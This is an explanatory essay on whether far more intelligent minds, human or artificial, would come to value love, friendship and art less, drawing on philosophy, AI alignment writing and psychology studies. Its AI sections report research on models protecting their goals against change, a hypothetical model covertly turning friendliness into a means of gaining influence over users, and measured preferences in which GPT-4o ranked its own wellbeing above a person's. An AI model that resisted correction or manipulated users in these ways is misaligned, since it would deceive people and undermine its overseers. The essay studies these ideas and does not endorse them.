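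A realist might reply that people have thought hard about their values for thousands of years, and that this has surely corrected some of evolution's mistakes. But Street points out that we can assess a value only by using other values, together with facts. If selection has distorted all our values, checking some against others won't bring us any closer to the truth.

The fourth step compares two explanations of why we value what we do. According to the tracking account, our ancestors made certain judgements because the judgements were true and recognising the truth was useful. According to the adaptive link account, which Street prefers, the judgements were useful because they led our ancestors to behave in ways that produced more descendants, whether or not the judgements were true.

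| What needs explaining | Tracking account | Adaptive link account |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Parents think they should care for their children. | They should, and it helped them to see this. | Parents who thought so looked after their children, and left more of them. |
| People tend to favour their own group. | No good explanation, if we decide on reflection that this is wrong. | They helped relatives and people likely to return the help. |
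| Nobody thinks that an object's being purple is a reason to scream at it. | It isn't one. | Screaming at purple things would have been useless or harmful. |

The adaptive link account is also simpler, because it doesn't need independent truths about value, and it is clearer how it works. An animal benefits from noticing a predator because the predator might eat it, but a truth about value poses no such danger.

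Realists have replied in several ways. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that the three main objections to the tracking account all fail. Skarsaune, in *Darwin and moral realism*, argues that realists can accept one side of the dilemma if a particular claim about value is true and the other side if it is false. Either way, he thinks, evolutionary theory gives realists no new reason to worry about how we could know truths about value. *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street’s Darwinian Dilemma* (2011), a handout for a philosophy course, describes another common reply. If the argument refutes realism about reasons for action, it should also refute realism about reasons for belief, which many people would find much harder to give up. Street writes in a note that she thinks the argument does apply to reasons for belief.

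Friendship can be valuable on either account. If the tracking account is right, evolution may have helped us to see that friendship is valuable. If Street is right, friendship can still have value, though not independently of all valuing creatures. She thinks that breaking a bone really is bad because we evolved to mind it, and we still mind it after examining that attitude in light of everything else we care about. Carla can think about her friendship in the same way. Street's view would be a problem for someone who loved their friends only because they thought this was required regardless of what anyone values, but few people make friends for that reason.

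Street's view still allows people to be wrong about what is worthwhile. Someone who thinks outsiders deserve worse treatment is wrong if he would drop that idea after testing it thoroughly against his other values. Carla could be wrong about friendship in the same way, and a smarter mind might notice a conflict in her values she had overlooked. But it would have to find something she cares about that counts against her friendship, and pointing out that she evolved to have friends wouldn't be enough.

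The argument applies equally to the observer. Street says that a similar dilemma arises for any cause, not only evolution, that has influenced someone's values enough, provided that the best explanation of those values doesn't mention independent truths. If an alien species that reproduces by spores and never raises its young thought attachment was worthless, we could explain that opinion without supposing it was true. The values of a superintelligent machine would come from how people built and trained it. If the machine claimed that friendship was worthless whatever anyone thought of it, we could ask what its training had to do with that truth. It couldn't answer simply by pointing to its intelligence, since it too would have to test its values by using other values.

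So a defender of premise 5 can't use this argument only against us. If it gives us a reason to distrust our belief that friendship is independently valuable, it gives the observer a similar reason to distrust its belief that friendship is independently worthless.

### Love from an unloving process

Some people accept all this and still feel that competition between genes is a sordid origin for love. Yudkowsky tried to remove that feeling in two essays. In *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007), he asks why we don't care only about spreading our genes, since that is all selection favours. An animal that cared only about this would eat only if it knew that food would help it reproduce, and our animal ancestors couldn't work out that eating sugary fruit in autumn would help them have offspring the next summer. Evolution gave them more immediate rewards instead, such as the fruit's pleasant taste. When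 our ancestors became clever enough to plan for the long term, they used this ability to get the things they already enjoyed.

As a result, people want music, chocolate and the company of their friends for their own sake, and they use contraception without feeling that they've missed the point of sex. Yudkowsky calls this "a thousand shards of desire". His account also separates why evolution produced a feeling from what a person with that feeling wants. Leo had a hidden motive, and Tom was right to mind. But a mother who adopts a child isn't secretly trying to spread her genes. She loves the child, and the genes are part of the history of how humans became able to love children. An evolutionary explanation of love is therefore much more like the school register than like Leo's wages.

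Yudkowsky's *Thou Art Godshatter* imagines evolution as a fairy with a single obsession. His *The Gift We Give To Tomorrow* (2008) is a dialogue between someone who is amazed that a process as cruel as evolution could produce love and someone who keeps explaining how it did. The explainer argues that love had to come from something that wasn't love, because if it could come only from earlier love, it could never have started. When the other speaker accuses him of explaining away the beauty of a flower, he replies that he has merely explained it, and that knowing the story behind it adds to his enjoyment.

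He makes a similar point about art. One would have to look at a human brain to measure the beauty of a Bach fugue, because the sound waves carry no label for it. A mind unlike ours could understand every note and be bored. This fits the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal.

This defence doesn't show that love is good. Revenge and contempt for outsiders evolved too, and the explainer in the dialogue admits that humans aren't always nice. If an ugly origin doesn't make love worse, it doesn't make contempt worse either, so we need some other way to judge which of them is good.

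In a comment on the second essay, one reader suspected that our culture is biased in love's favour because it ignores the broken hearts, the divorces and the demands people make on one another in its name. Whether or not that's fair, it is a better kind of criticism than pointing to love's origin, because it is about what love does to people. A smarter observer might know much more than we do about these harms, and we'd have good reason to listen.

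### Values that could have been different

Yudkowsky ends *Thou Art Godshatter* by saying "So what?" to the fact that our tastes came from evolution. Someone could respond the same way to losing them. If we care about friendship only because of accidents of our evolution and our lives, it may seem odd to mind if a later version of us cares about something else.

The online forum LessWrong has an index of essays on *value drift*, meaning changes in final values that the earlier self would not endorse. In one of them, *Let Values Drift* (2019), Gordon Seidoh Worley doubts that we should fear such changes. Worley argues that values are patterns in what we do and judge to be good, rather than possessions we can lose, and that we should expect them to change with our circumstances. Some effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers, worry that they will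 become less altruistic as they age. Worley would accept this, because certain conditions caused them to care and those conditions may change. Worley suspects that people who want to prevent value drift are simply attached to their present values and afraid of change.

One commenter raised two objections. The first was that every value has causes, so having a cause doesn't show whether a value is worth keeping. The second was that anyone who says we shouldn't protect values that could have been different is telling us what we should do, which relies on a value of their own. That value could also have been different, so the principle would leave us with nothing worth protecting. The commenter was no more troubled by the values they might have had than a race winner is by the possible races someone else would have won.

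Worley replied that the essay wasn't meant to tell anyone what to do. But Worley also wrote that no value was worth preserving against drift, and that it seemed odd to be attached to anything except what is useful and adaptive in one's circumstances. This makes the objection harder to answer, because a thing is useful only for some purpose, and Worley would need to explain why that purpose deserves more loyalty than friendship does.

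Worley is more convincing in saying that a change of values can be an improvement. Another commenter pointed out that we'd think something was wrong with an adult who still had exactly the values they had at six. A third distinguished changing one's mind because of a new moral argument from changing it because a cosmic ray has altered one's brain. Both changes have causes, and either might have gone differently. If Carla came to value her friendship less because she realised that her friend had been cruel to her for years, she might later be glad of the change. But if the cause was a brain operation that had damaged her capacity for affection, her family would ask the surgeon whether he could reverse it.

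## Do more intelligent minds come to want different things?

Premise 4 predicts that a mind far more intelligent than ours would find love, art and friendship shallow. This requires either that such minds never cared about these things, or that people stop caring about them as they become more intelligent. The change has to come from greater intelligence itself, since a brain injury could also change what Carla cares about without making her any more intelligent. Nobody has met a superintelligence, so the evidence is mostly arguments about how minds work, plus some measurements of AI models that differ in ability.

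### From supermorality to orthogonality

Some people have expected nearly the opposite of premise 4. In *My Childhood Death Spiral*, Yudkowsky recalls that as a teenager in the 1990s he thought superintelligence would "necessarily imply supermorality". He had used his intelligence to work out his own code of ethics, and he couldn't imagine explaining a puzzle about cooperation to a chimpanzee. One reader of the essay imagined a cow having the same thought about superintelligence as it was slaughtered.

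*The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* describes the argument he built on this belief. If life had no meaning, no choice would be better than any other, so he could ignore that possibility and act as if life had meaning. Humans had failed to discover what the meaning was, so they should build a superintelligence to find out. He later saw that he had assumed any mind that worked out what it should do would feel bound to do it. A superintelligence might understand perfectly what humans mean by "right" and have no interest in it.

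According to *My Naturalistic Awakening*, Yudkowsky changed his mind while writing a science-fiction story about a physical effect that forces certain outcomes. Neither the effect nor natural selection thinks, but both steer the world into a narrow range of outcomes, as a human planner does. Yudkowsky realised that such a process could steer towards anything, depending on its utility function, a rule that scores outcomes. He also realised that an AI goal system he had designed in 1997 would have wiped out humanity and turned everything within its reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run. When a commenter objected that not every mind works like this, he agreed that human minds don't.

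*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gave the idea its standard form, the orthogonality thesis. It treats intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary", so more or less any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with any final goal. Bostrom, too, uses "intelligence" to mean only skill at predicting and planning, which can serve any goal. A brilliant machine could therefore devote itself to human friendship, to calculating the decimals of pi, or to counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

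Bostrom gives several reasons why even a very intelligent mind might not come to want what really matters. If Hume was right that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire, discovering what matters would not be enough to move the mind to act, and even if he was wrong, a strong enough desire could override the discovery. A superb planner might also lack whatever ability it takes to grasp moral truths. Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, about a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit thinks this preference is irrational, but the man could still be extremely good at getting what he prefers.

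*emergent morality in ai weakens the orthogonality thesis* accepts that this kind of argument works for a mind's final goal, but finds it much weaker for how the mind pursues that goal. For example, a machine that wanted only to calculate decimals of pi might have to keep its promises to the electricians who supplied its power, even though it wouldn't care about them.

Bostrom also notes exceptions to the thesis. A very simple mind may not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that badly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. More importantly, the thesis is about which minds are possible, not which are likely or easy to build. Bostrom thinks it would probably be easier to build a superintelligence that valued only decimals of pi than one with human values.

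So the orthogonality thesis doesn't settle whether premise 4 is true. If the thesis is right, some possible superintelligences would find friendship dull and others would treasure it, and a defender of premise 4 has to explain why we should expect the first kind. Which kind we should expect may depend on how the mind is created. Bostrom suggests that if engineers copied a human brain into a computer and then made the copy superintelligent, it might keep some of the original person's motivations, although the copying or the enhancement could corrupt them.

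### Why a mind might protect its goals

Suppose a surgeon offers Carla an operation that would double her intelligence but leave her indifferent to her friend. The later Carla would have no regrets. But the present Carla wants her friend to do well and can see that she would stop helping after the operation, so she has a reason to refuse.

An agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it still has them in the future, so it usually has a reason to prevent changes to them, whatever they are. Bostrom calls this goal-content integrity. It doesn't apply to instrumental goals, which an intelligent agent will revise all the time.

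In some cases, though, an agent might change a final goal so that others would trust it to keep a bargain, or because it wanted to become more compassionate. It might also drop part of a complicated goal if that part mattered too rarely to be worth storing. Bostrom gives the example of people who decide to have a child, expecting to love the child for its own sake, though they may not like children yet. He also thinks that people often let their values drift because they don't know exactly what their values are.

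The argument assumes that the agent can foresee a change and refuse it. Carla might not notice if her affection faded over twenty years of small enhancements that each seemed harmless. Still, a more intelligent person should be better at predicting such effects, and someone who valued her friends would have a reason to look for them. This makes premise 4 less likely to be true of people who choose their own enhancements carefully.

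### Could a machine reason its way to ethics?

Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, argues that Bostrom relies on too sharp a line between final goals and the means to them. Even the apparently simple goal of making as many paperclips as possible leaves open whether staples count, whether clips too small to hold any paper count, and whether a clip still counts after the machine has turned all the paper, and everyone who might have used it, into more clips. Programmers couldn't answer every such question in advance, so the machine would have to learn the details of its goal. Petersen thinks it would do this by looking for coherence, adjusting its beliefs and goals until they fit together, without treating any of them as beyond revision.

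A coherent planner also has to cooperate with its future self. Petersen illustrates this with Hortense, a character Street invented, who shares the strange attitude to Tuesdays. She books a painful operation for a Tuesday to save a little money on anaesthetic. But she knows that when Tuesday comes she will be horrified and want to cancel, so she may have to hire thugs to drag her there. She seems more like two people in conflict than one person with an odd preference.

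Petersen then extends the argument from future selves to other people. If a program can copy itself, there may be no sharp difference between its future self and a descendant that carries on the same project. The machine would see that it was carrying on its human designers' project. To find out what its goal was, it would ask why they wanted paperclips, and it would probably conclude that they wanted clips they could use. The designers' goals are in turn connected with other people's. Petersen thinks a machine that tried to make all these goals cohere would be doing something very close to ethical reasoning.

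The hardest step to accept is the one from having designers to having duties to them. The machine could know exactly why people wanted paperclips and treat this as an interesting fact about people. We know roughly why we evolved a taste for sugar, but that doesn't make us feel obliged to have more children. Petersen mentions a related objection from the philosopher Allan Gibbard, that a tyrant like Caligula could be perfectly consistent in seeking to maximise suffering. Petersen also concedes that his argument might not apply to a goal simple enough to program precisely, such as making clips of one exact size and alloy. He puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30%.

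Even if Petersen is right, his argument doesn't support premise 4, because a machine that worked out its own goals by fitting everyone's together would have to take account of how much people care about their friends.

### Does competition favour certain goals?

Other critics of orthogonality think intelligence would change a mind's goals without making it any kinder. The AI researcher Jessica Taylor thinks a mind's values would change in some way as it became more intelligent, but that very intelligent minds wouldn't all end up valuing the same things. She calls this the obliqueness thesis because it puts values at an angle to intelligence somewhere between a right angle, where the two are independent, and a diagonal, where all very intelligent minds share the same values.

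*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026), an essay by the blogger lumpenspace, summarises her main reason, which is that a mind doesn't divide neatly into beliefs that improve with intelligence and values that are unaffected by them. Some of what we call values depends on the mind's concepts, language and picture of itself, and when these improve, the values change too.

Human friendship seems to be mixed up with the rest of the mind in this way. *Ah Motiva 2* (2025) gives the example of someone who sees an old friend and feels a rush of warmth that quickly fades, because their old habits of being together have become unfamiliar. It concludes that a human value isn't one piece of the brain, one concept or one plan, though it leaves open whether a more cleanly designed mind could keep its values separate. If that's right, a large increase in Carla's intelligence would almost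 certainly alter her friendships, since it would change what she talks about and what she finds funny. She might grow apart from some friends and become closer to others.

Taylor doesn't think that all intelligent minds would arrive at the same values. Lumpenspace makes a stronger claim, that minds tend towards valuing intelligence itself as they become more intelligent. Lumpenspace's essay accepts that a brilliant paperclip-maker is possible, and that intelligence doesn't produce human morality. But it argues that a paperclip-maker would be at a disadvantage when minds have to compete and improve themselves. It would have to keep translating the idea of a paperclip into more and more advanced physics, and resist changes to its goals that would make it more effective, while its rivals could put that effort into becoming more capable. The essay takes this idea from the philosopher Nick Land,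 who held that drives such as self-preservation and acquiring resources begin as means and become goals in themselves.

A common answer is that the paperclip-maker could pursue science and power as means to paperclips and do just as well. Lumpenspace grants that it would behave similarly at first but doubts that its old goal would last. In the essay, the crux is whether one machine with a silly goal could win so quickly that no competition remained. Lumpenspace replies that keeping control of everything forever would demand more and more intelligence. A reader objected that ants do very well without much intelligence, and that swarms of simple, fast-copying programs might outcompete very clever ones. Lumpenspace answered that ants aren't competing with us for control of the universe, and that if they were, we could change their environment faster than they could adapt.

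None of this contradicts the orthogonality thesis as Bostrom stated it, because competition affects which minds become common, not which are possible. But premise 4 is about what we should expect, and a mind that wanted only to become more intelligent would presumably care little about friendship, so a defender of the premise could make good use of this argument.

However, the essay's evidence about humans suggests the opposite. The essay notes that people, using their intelligence, have built rockets and developed abstract mathematics out of a primate's desire for status, and that they care about animals, dead strangers and fictional characters. Lumpenspace concludes that goals become broader as intelligence grows. If so, affection has become broader too. Our ancestors' attachment to a few relatives and allies has expanded so far that a person can cry over a character in a novel.

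### When a concept falls apart

A more intelligent mind may also discover that the thing it wanted doesn't exist, or doesn't exist in the form it had imagined. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, describes what happens when a machine's goal refers to things that are missing from its improved model of the world. He imagines a machine whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which its designers defined by the movement of atoms. When the machine learns quantum physics, in which atoms aren't clearly defined objects, it understands the region better but no longer knows what would count as success.

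Designers could avoid the problem by giving the machine a goal about its own sensory inputs, since it will have those whatever it learns about physics. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because designers care about a room's temperature rather than the thermometer reading, which the machine might learn to tamper with. He looks instead for a way to translate the machine's old goal into its new model of the world.

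De Blanc's test case is a machine whose model of the world is a corridor with four squares and whose goal is to stand at the right-hand end. It can detect only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. De Blanc's program searches for a way to match the squares in the two models so that their predictions about where a step will take the machine and what it will see agree as closely as possible. In the best of ten runs, the program matched each end of the old corridor with the same end of the new one and split the new middle square about evenly between the two old middle squares, so the machine's goal was still to stand at the right-hand end. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc, and it requires too much computation for large models, but it shows how a goal can sometimes survive a change in what a mind believes exists.

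Some human goals wouldn't survive a better understanding of the world. If Carla valued her friendship only because she believed fate had arranged it before they were born, and she then stopped believing in fate, nothing in her new view of the world would replace that reason. But most people don't value their friends for reasons like that. If Carla learns that her friend is a pattern in quantum fields, the friend will still make her laugh and need a lift home from the hospital.

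A superintelligence would probably keep some concept of friendship as well. In *Value systematization*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo argues that even superintelligences will need concepts at many levels, not just for the world's smallest parts. A mind could predict where Carla would be on Thursday evening much more easily by knowing who her friends were than by following every particle in her body. Copying people would raise harder problems. If engineers made two exact copies of Carla's friend, Carla would have to decide whether she now had two friends or three, or whether her old idea of a friend no longer applied.

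### When many values become one

Ngo's main subject is value systematisation, in which a mind comes to see its old values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. He compares this to physicists coming to treat Newton's mechanics as a special case of general relativity. His clearest human example is utilitarians, who start with much the same moral feelings as everyone else and come to think that what matters is maximising welfare.

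A new, simpler value may clash with some of the old ones. Ngo calls the pull towards keeping one's existing values conservatism, and thinks utilitarianism appeals mainly to people who care far more about simplicity than about conservatism. Even they don't simplify everything. People often try to systematise their moral views, but rarely feel any need to systematise their taste in food. Ngo expects that AI systems may systematise their values less than we do, partly because they will have less need to economise on memory and data.

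Of all the ways intelligence might change values, this seems the most likely to change how someone treats a friend. Suppose Carla concludes that only total welfare has final value. Her friend is in hospital and wants to see her, but Carla could do slightly more good by spending the evening raising money for strangers. She now values the friendship only as a means to welfare, so in principle she should skip the visit. She might go anyway, because utilitarians usually rely on good habits instead of recalculating every choice, but her friend would still have reason to feel that the friendship had changed.

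Even this change wouldn't quite fulfil premise 4. Carla no longer thinks friendship is good in itself, but she still thinks it is good because it makes people happy. Her intelligence also didn't force her to choose welfare as the basic value. She could instead have united her values under caring for particular people, and concluded that fundraising matters because every stranger is somebody's friend.

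Values can also become narrower. Ngo gives the example of people who start out caring about friendships in general and gradually come to care mainly about specific friends. He calls this value concretisation and treats it as complementary to systematisation. He has little experimental evidence about either process in AI, and offers his account as a framework for thinking about them.

One of his examples for AI is more disturbing than Carla's. A model might learn to value both emotional connections with its users and appearing trustworthy, then merge the two into the broader aim of gaining influence over people. It might stay just as friendly for a long time, but only as a means to that influence.

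### When there is nothing left to learn

Most people have grown bored with something that became too easy, which may be part of why premise 4 seems plausible. Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, offers a theory of this boredom that treats learning as compression, which means finding a shorter description of the same observations. For instance, Newton's law of gravity briefly describes the motion of a vast number of falling objects.

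On this theory, when someone compares similar things, the one they can describe most briefly seems the most beautiful to them. A thing is more interesting the faster they are finding shorter descriptions of it, so its interestingness is proportional to ∂B/∂t, where B is its beauty to them and t is time. Random static on a screen is boring because it has no pattern to discover, and sitting in the dark is boring because there is nothing further to discover.

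Noughts and crosses, or tic-tac-toe, is a good example. The invented figures below show how many bits of information a child would need to record a typical game, using what she has learned so far about how people play.

| What the child has learned | Bits per game | Bits saved by the latest discovery |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only the rules | 14 | – |
| Players block a row of two | 10 | 4 |
| A player can make two threats at once | 5 | 5 |
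| Careful players always draw | 4 | 1 |
| Nothing new for a year | 4 | 0 |

The child is most absorbed when she discovers the double threat. A year later she has stopped playing, although by Schmidhuber's measure the game is as beautiful to her as ever. A superintelligence might tire of chess, detective novels and most casual conversation in the same way.

A more intelligent mind might not tire of friends, though. Schmidhuber limits his theory to the rewards of learning. He explicitly leaves out the pleasure of a hot bath on a cold day and the beauty of a song that reminds someone of their first kiss. Much of what people enjoy in friendship is more like the bath than like learning something new. Carla may have heard her friend's story about the lost passport a dozen times and still be delighted to see her. A father reading a picture book for the fortieth time may be sick of the book but happy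 to be reading it to his daughter.

Getting to know someone is also part of friendship, and that part could end. If Carla became vastly more intelligent and her friend didn't, she might soon be able to predict everything her friend would say, and want to spend some of the week with other people. Art is at greater risk of losing its appeal, because people often value a film or a painting for what they discover in it. But people listen to songs they know by heart, so discovery can't be all they want from music.

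Noughts and crosses didn't change when the girl gave it up, and her little brother may be about to discover the double threat.

### What AI models prefer

AI models already differ greatly in ability, so researchers can check whether the more capable ones prefer different things. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin et al., 2025) tested 23 language models on 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot". Each question asked the model which of two outcomes it would prefer and allowed only A or B as an answer. The researchers asked each question repeatedly, with the outcomes in both orders, and counted how often the model chose each one. Because 500 outcomes make 124,750 possible pairs, they used a procedure to select the most informative pairs.

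They then looked for a set of scores that would explain each model's choices. Every outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x). The variance allows for some inconsistency. The chance that the model chooses x over y is Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) ÷ √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the parrot has an average utility of 1.0, a goldfish has 0.2, and both have a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the parrot about 79% of the time. A model's preferences are coherent if one set of scores predicts nearly all of its choices.

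The models' preferences were more coherent in larger models and in those with higher scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Mazeika and colleagues looked for cycles, in which a model prefers a parrot to a goldfish and a goldfish to a hamster, but a hamster to a parrot. A model that chose at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of sets of three options. The largest models did so in less than 1%. The researchers also asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest utility for them more than 60% of the time.

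More capable models also had more similar preferences to one another. Mazeika and colleagues think this is probably because large models learn from overlapping collections of text, so the similarity may not show that intelligence itself leads minds to want the same things. Isolating the effect of intelligence would require comparing models that learned from very different material. The researchers also retrained a model to match the preferences of a citizens' assembly, and its political bias fell, even on questions outside its training. So training can change a model's preferences without first making it more intelligent, as the orthogonality thesis would lead us to expect.

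To find out how models regard changes to their own values, Mazeika and colleagues added descriptions of futures in which a model's preference between two outcomes had reversed. Reversing the preference for a parrot over a goldfish, whose utilities are only 0.8 apart, would be a mild change, while reversing a preference between outcomes with utilities of 3 and −2 would be severe. Larger models tended to disfavour severe reversals more. This fits Bostrom's argument that agents have reason to protect their goals, but the researchers note that they did not find models actively resisting changes to their values. The models may also have picked up the attitude from human writing, since people generally dislike the idea of someone rewriting their values.

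It isn't clear how far these answers reveal stable preferences. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Yet Mazeika and colleagues say that the same model may deny preferring one country's people to another's when asked directly. Asking each question in both orders removes one distortion, because a model that always answered A would come out as indifferent between everything. But even a model with perfectly consistent answers could give a different ranking if the researchers reworded the questions, let it answer "neither", or asked it to explain its reasons first.

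*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that no single utility function could capture a living thing's values, because organisms have many ways of telling good from bad, which evolved at different times and are used in different situations. That could be true of people even if one set of scores fits a language model's choices among 500 sentences. The paper also argues that AI doesn't value its own survival at others' expense, because it has no drive to maintain itself as organisms do. GPT-4o's answers about its own wellbeing are hard to reconcile with this, unless the questionnaire partly produced them.

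These experiments offer little support for premise 4. None of Mazeika and colleagues' main findings concerns love or friendship. The larger models were strongly opposed to gaining power by force, which doesn't suggest that they had become indifferent to people. Companies have also released much more capable models since early 2025, and the trends may not have continued in them.

A better test would follow a single mind as it became more intelligent. Lumpenspace says it would count against the selection argument if increasingly capable models kept exactly the goals they were trained on, even as their understanding of the world changed fundamentally. Comparing a small model with a large one can't show whether this happens, just as comparing Carla with a cleverer neighbour can't show what would happen to Carla's friendships if she became cleverer.

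## Do more intelligent people value love, friendship and art less?

Carla and her cleverer neighbour are at least both human, with much the same needs and feelings. If intelligence itself made love, friendship and art look shallow, we might expect the cleverest people to care about these things a little less than everyone else. Psychologists have tested the intelligence of well over a hundred thousand people and asked them about their friends, families, tastes and opinions. These studies are the only direct evidence of how intelligence and values are related in humans, but almost all of them compare different people rather than follow one person whose intelligence changes.

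### Time with friends

The finding that looks most like premise 4 comes from *Country roads, take me home ... to my friends* (Li and Kanazawa, 2016), which used an American survey of 15,197 people aged 18 to 28. Interviewers asked them how satisfied they were with their lives, from 1 to 5, and how many times in the past week they had hung out with friends or talked to them on the phone for more than five minutes. A short vocabulary test served as the measure of intelligence.

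Once Li and Kanazawa allowed for marriage, people who saw more of their friends were slightly more satisfied. Without that adjustment, seeing friends seemed unrelated to satisfaction, because married people were happier than others and saw their friends less. With the adjustment, the link between seeing friends and satisfaction differed with intelligence.

| Group | Satisfaction, friends less than twice a week | Satisfaction, friends nearly every day | Difference in standard deviations |
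| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IQ about 81 | 4.116 | 4.159 | 0.05 |
| IQ about 116 | 4.131 | 4.106 | −0.03 |

Brighter people who saw their friends nearly every day were less satisfied, on average, than brighter people who saw them less often, by 0.025 points on a five-point scale. We'd get the same difference if 25 in every thousand of the more sociable people had chosen the next answer down. If we picked one person at random from each of these groups, the less sociable one would be the more satisfied about 51% of the time.

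Li and Kanazawa call these people "extremely" intelligent, but roughly one person in six has an IQ that high. They showed that the relation between friends and satisfaction changed with intelligence (p = .014), but they didn't run the usual follow-up test of whether the small downward trend in the brighter group could be due to chance. They acknowledge that the differences they found are very small and that a survey like this can't establish causes.

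They explain the result with what they call the savanna theory of happiness. Our ancestors needed friends and allies to survive, so having little contact with friends still makes us unhappy, even though we can now buy food from strangers. On this theory, general intelligence evolved to solve unfamiliar problems, so it helps people adapt to unfamiliar conditions such as a life with few friends. This might explain why bright people's satisfaction depends less on their friends, but not why seeing more of them would make anyone less satisfied. It also doesn't imply that bright people have found something wrong with friendship, since a person who copes well with living abroad may still love home.

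Quartz reports another explanation from Carol Graham, a Brookings Institution researcher who studies the economics of happiness. She suggested that more intelligent people spend less time socialising because they are focused on some longer-term goal. But in Li and Kanazawa's data, more intelligent people socialised more. The correlation was 0.12, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. That is weak, but it is further from zero than the result that made the news, and in the opposite direction.

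Li and Kanazawa suggest that people may not realise how their friends affect their satisfaction, or may not be free to choose how often they see them. Either could be true, but satisfaction is a poor measure of what someone values. If Carla spent every evening for a month at her friend's hospital bed, she would probably report lower satisfaction with her life as a whole, but that wouldn't mean she had stopped caring about her friend.

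Researchers later looked for the same reversal among 193 members of the Hungarian branch of Mensa, a society for people who score in the top 2% on intelligence tests, but didn't find it. Members with larger networks of friends reported higher wellbeing, with a correlation of 0.36 that hardly changed after adjusting for vocabulary. The researchers asked about the size of people's networks rather than how often they met, so this wasn't an exact repeat of the original study. People who join a society may also be unusually keen on company. Still, the result is some evidence against the idea that very intelligent people are better off with less company.

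### Family and careers

Another way to find out what bright people value is to ask them after they have had time to pursue it. In *Life paths and accomplishments of mathematically precocious males and females four decades later*, Lubinski, Benbow and Kell (2014) surveyed 1,650 people, then about 50 years old, who had been in the top 1% for mathematical reasoning at age 13. Many had been very successful. About 4% had tenure at a major research university, and the group held 681 patents in total.

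The survey included three open questions about what mattered in participants' lives. The ranges below cover the men and the women in two groups recruited a few years apart.

| Question | Mentioned family | Mentioned work or career |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What makes your life worth living? | 60–69% | 12–20% |
| What are you most proud of having done? | 78–84% | 36–52% |
| What matters most for fulfilment in life? | 33–46% | 10–18% |

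Far more of these people talked about their families than about their work, even though their work was unusually interesting. They were also very satisfied with their lives, scoring higher than 94% of the published norms.

Lubinski and colleagues didn't ask people of average ability the same questions, so the answers can't show whether intelligence makes people care about their families slightly less or slightly more. If 90% of the general public would say that family makes life worth living, 60% would be a considerable drop. But the survey is evidence against the stronger prediction that people at the top of the human range generally look down on family life.

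On average, the men in the group cared more about full-time work, a high income and having an impact, while the women cared more about their communities and having time for close relationships. 30% of the women but only 7% of the men said they would be unwilling to work 40 hours a week in their ideal job. Since everyone had been in the top 1%, intelligence probably accounts for little of the difference between them.

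### Art, ideas and other people

Anglim, Dunlop and colleagues (2022), in *Personality and Intelligence*, combined 272 studies that compared intelligence test scores with answers to personality questionnaires, covering 162,636 participants. Of the five broad traits that most such questionnaires measure, openness to experience correlated most strongly with intelligence, at 0.17. Openness includes curiosity, imagination and an interest in art.

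The narrower traits are more informative about premise 4. The table uses Anglim and colleagues' figures for one widely used questionnaire. The last column converts each correlation into the share of people with above-average intelligence who would also be above average on the trait, assuming both are normally distributed. This share would be 50% if intelligence and the trait were unrelated.

| Trait | Correlation with intelligence | Share above average |
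| --- | --- | --- |
| Interest in ideas | 0.25 | 58% |
| Appreciation of art and beauty | 0.06 | 52% |
| Trust in other people | 0.04 | 51% |
| Liking for order | −0.04 | 49% |
| Warmth | −0.05 | 48% |
| Altruism | −0.07 | 48% |
| Liking for company | −0.08 | 47% |

The result for art goes slightly against premise 4. Two other questionnaires gave correlations of 0.12 and 0.01. The link was stronger for tests of acquired knowledge, such as vocabulary, than for tests of solving unfamiliar problems, possibly because people who read a lot learn more words and also discover more art they like. If so, an interest in art may have more to do with how people use their intelligence than with how much they have.

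Warmth, altruism and liking for company fall slightly as intelligence rises, which gives premise 4 some support. But intelligence accounts for about a quarter of one percent of the variation in warmth. Results for kindness also depend on the questionnaire. A second measure of altruism had a correlation of −0.01 with intelligence, and two measures of compassion had correlations of 0.10 and 0.01.

The preference for less company is more consistent. But a person who dreads parties can still be devoted to two old friends. A liking for order also has a small negative correlation with intelligence, reaching −0.07 on some questionnaires. If the correlation for warmth meant that more intelligent people had realized friendship isn't worthwhile, the correlation for order would mean they had realized the same about tidiness.

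People rated themselves on all of these traits. A bright person might be as kind as others but more aware of the times they weren't. Also, most of the questions are about how people usually behave and feel, and few are about what they would give up for a friend.

### Opinions about society

Intelligence has a much stronger link with people's social attitudes. Deary, Batty and Gale (2008), in *Bright Children Become Enlightened Adults*, followed 7,070 people born in Britain during one week of April 1970. Their teachers gave them intelligence tests at age 10, and at 30 they answered 50 questions about their views. On average, the brighter children grew up to be less racist, more socially liberal, more supportive of working mothers and more trusting of democratic politics.

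Deary and colleagues estimated that a child one standard deviation above average in intelligence would be about 0.45 standard deviations more liberal as an adult, after allowing for the parents' social class and the child's later education and occupation. The estimate is for general traits inferred from several test and questionnaire scores, which usually makes a link look stronger than it would between any two actual scores. In *Social status, cognitive ability, and educational attainment as predictors of liberal social attitudes*, Schoon and colleagues (2010) ran a parallel study of 8,804 people born in 1958 and found a similar cluster of liberal attitudes, but trust in politics was largely separate from it.

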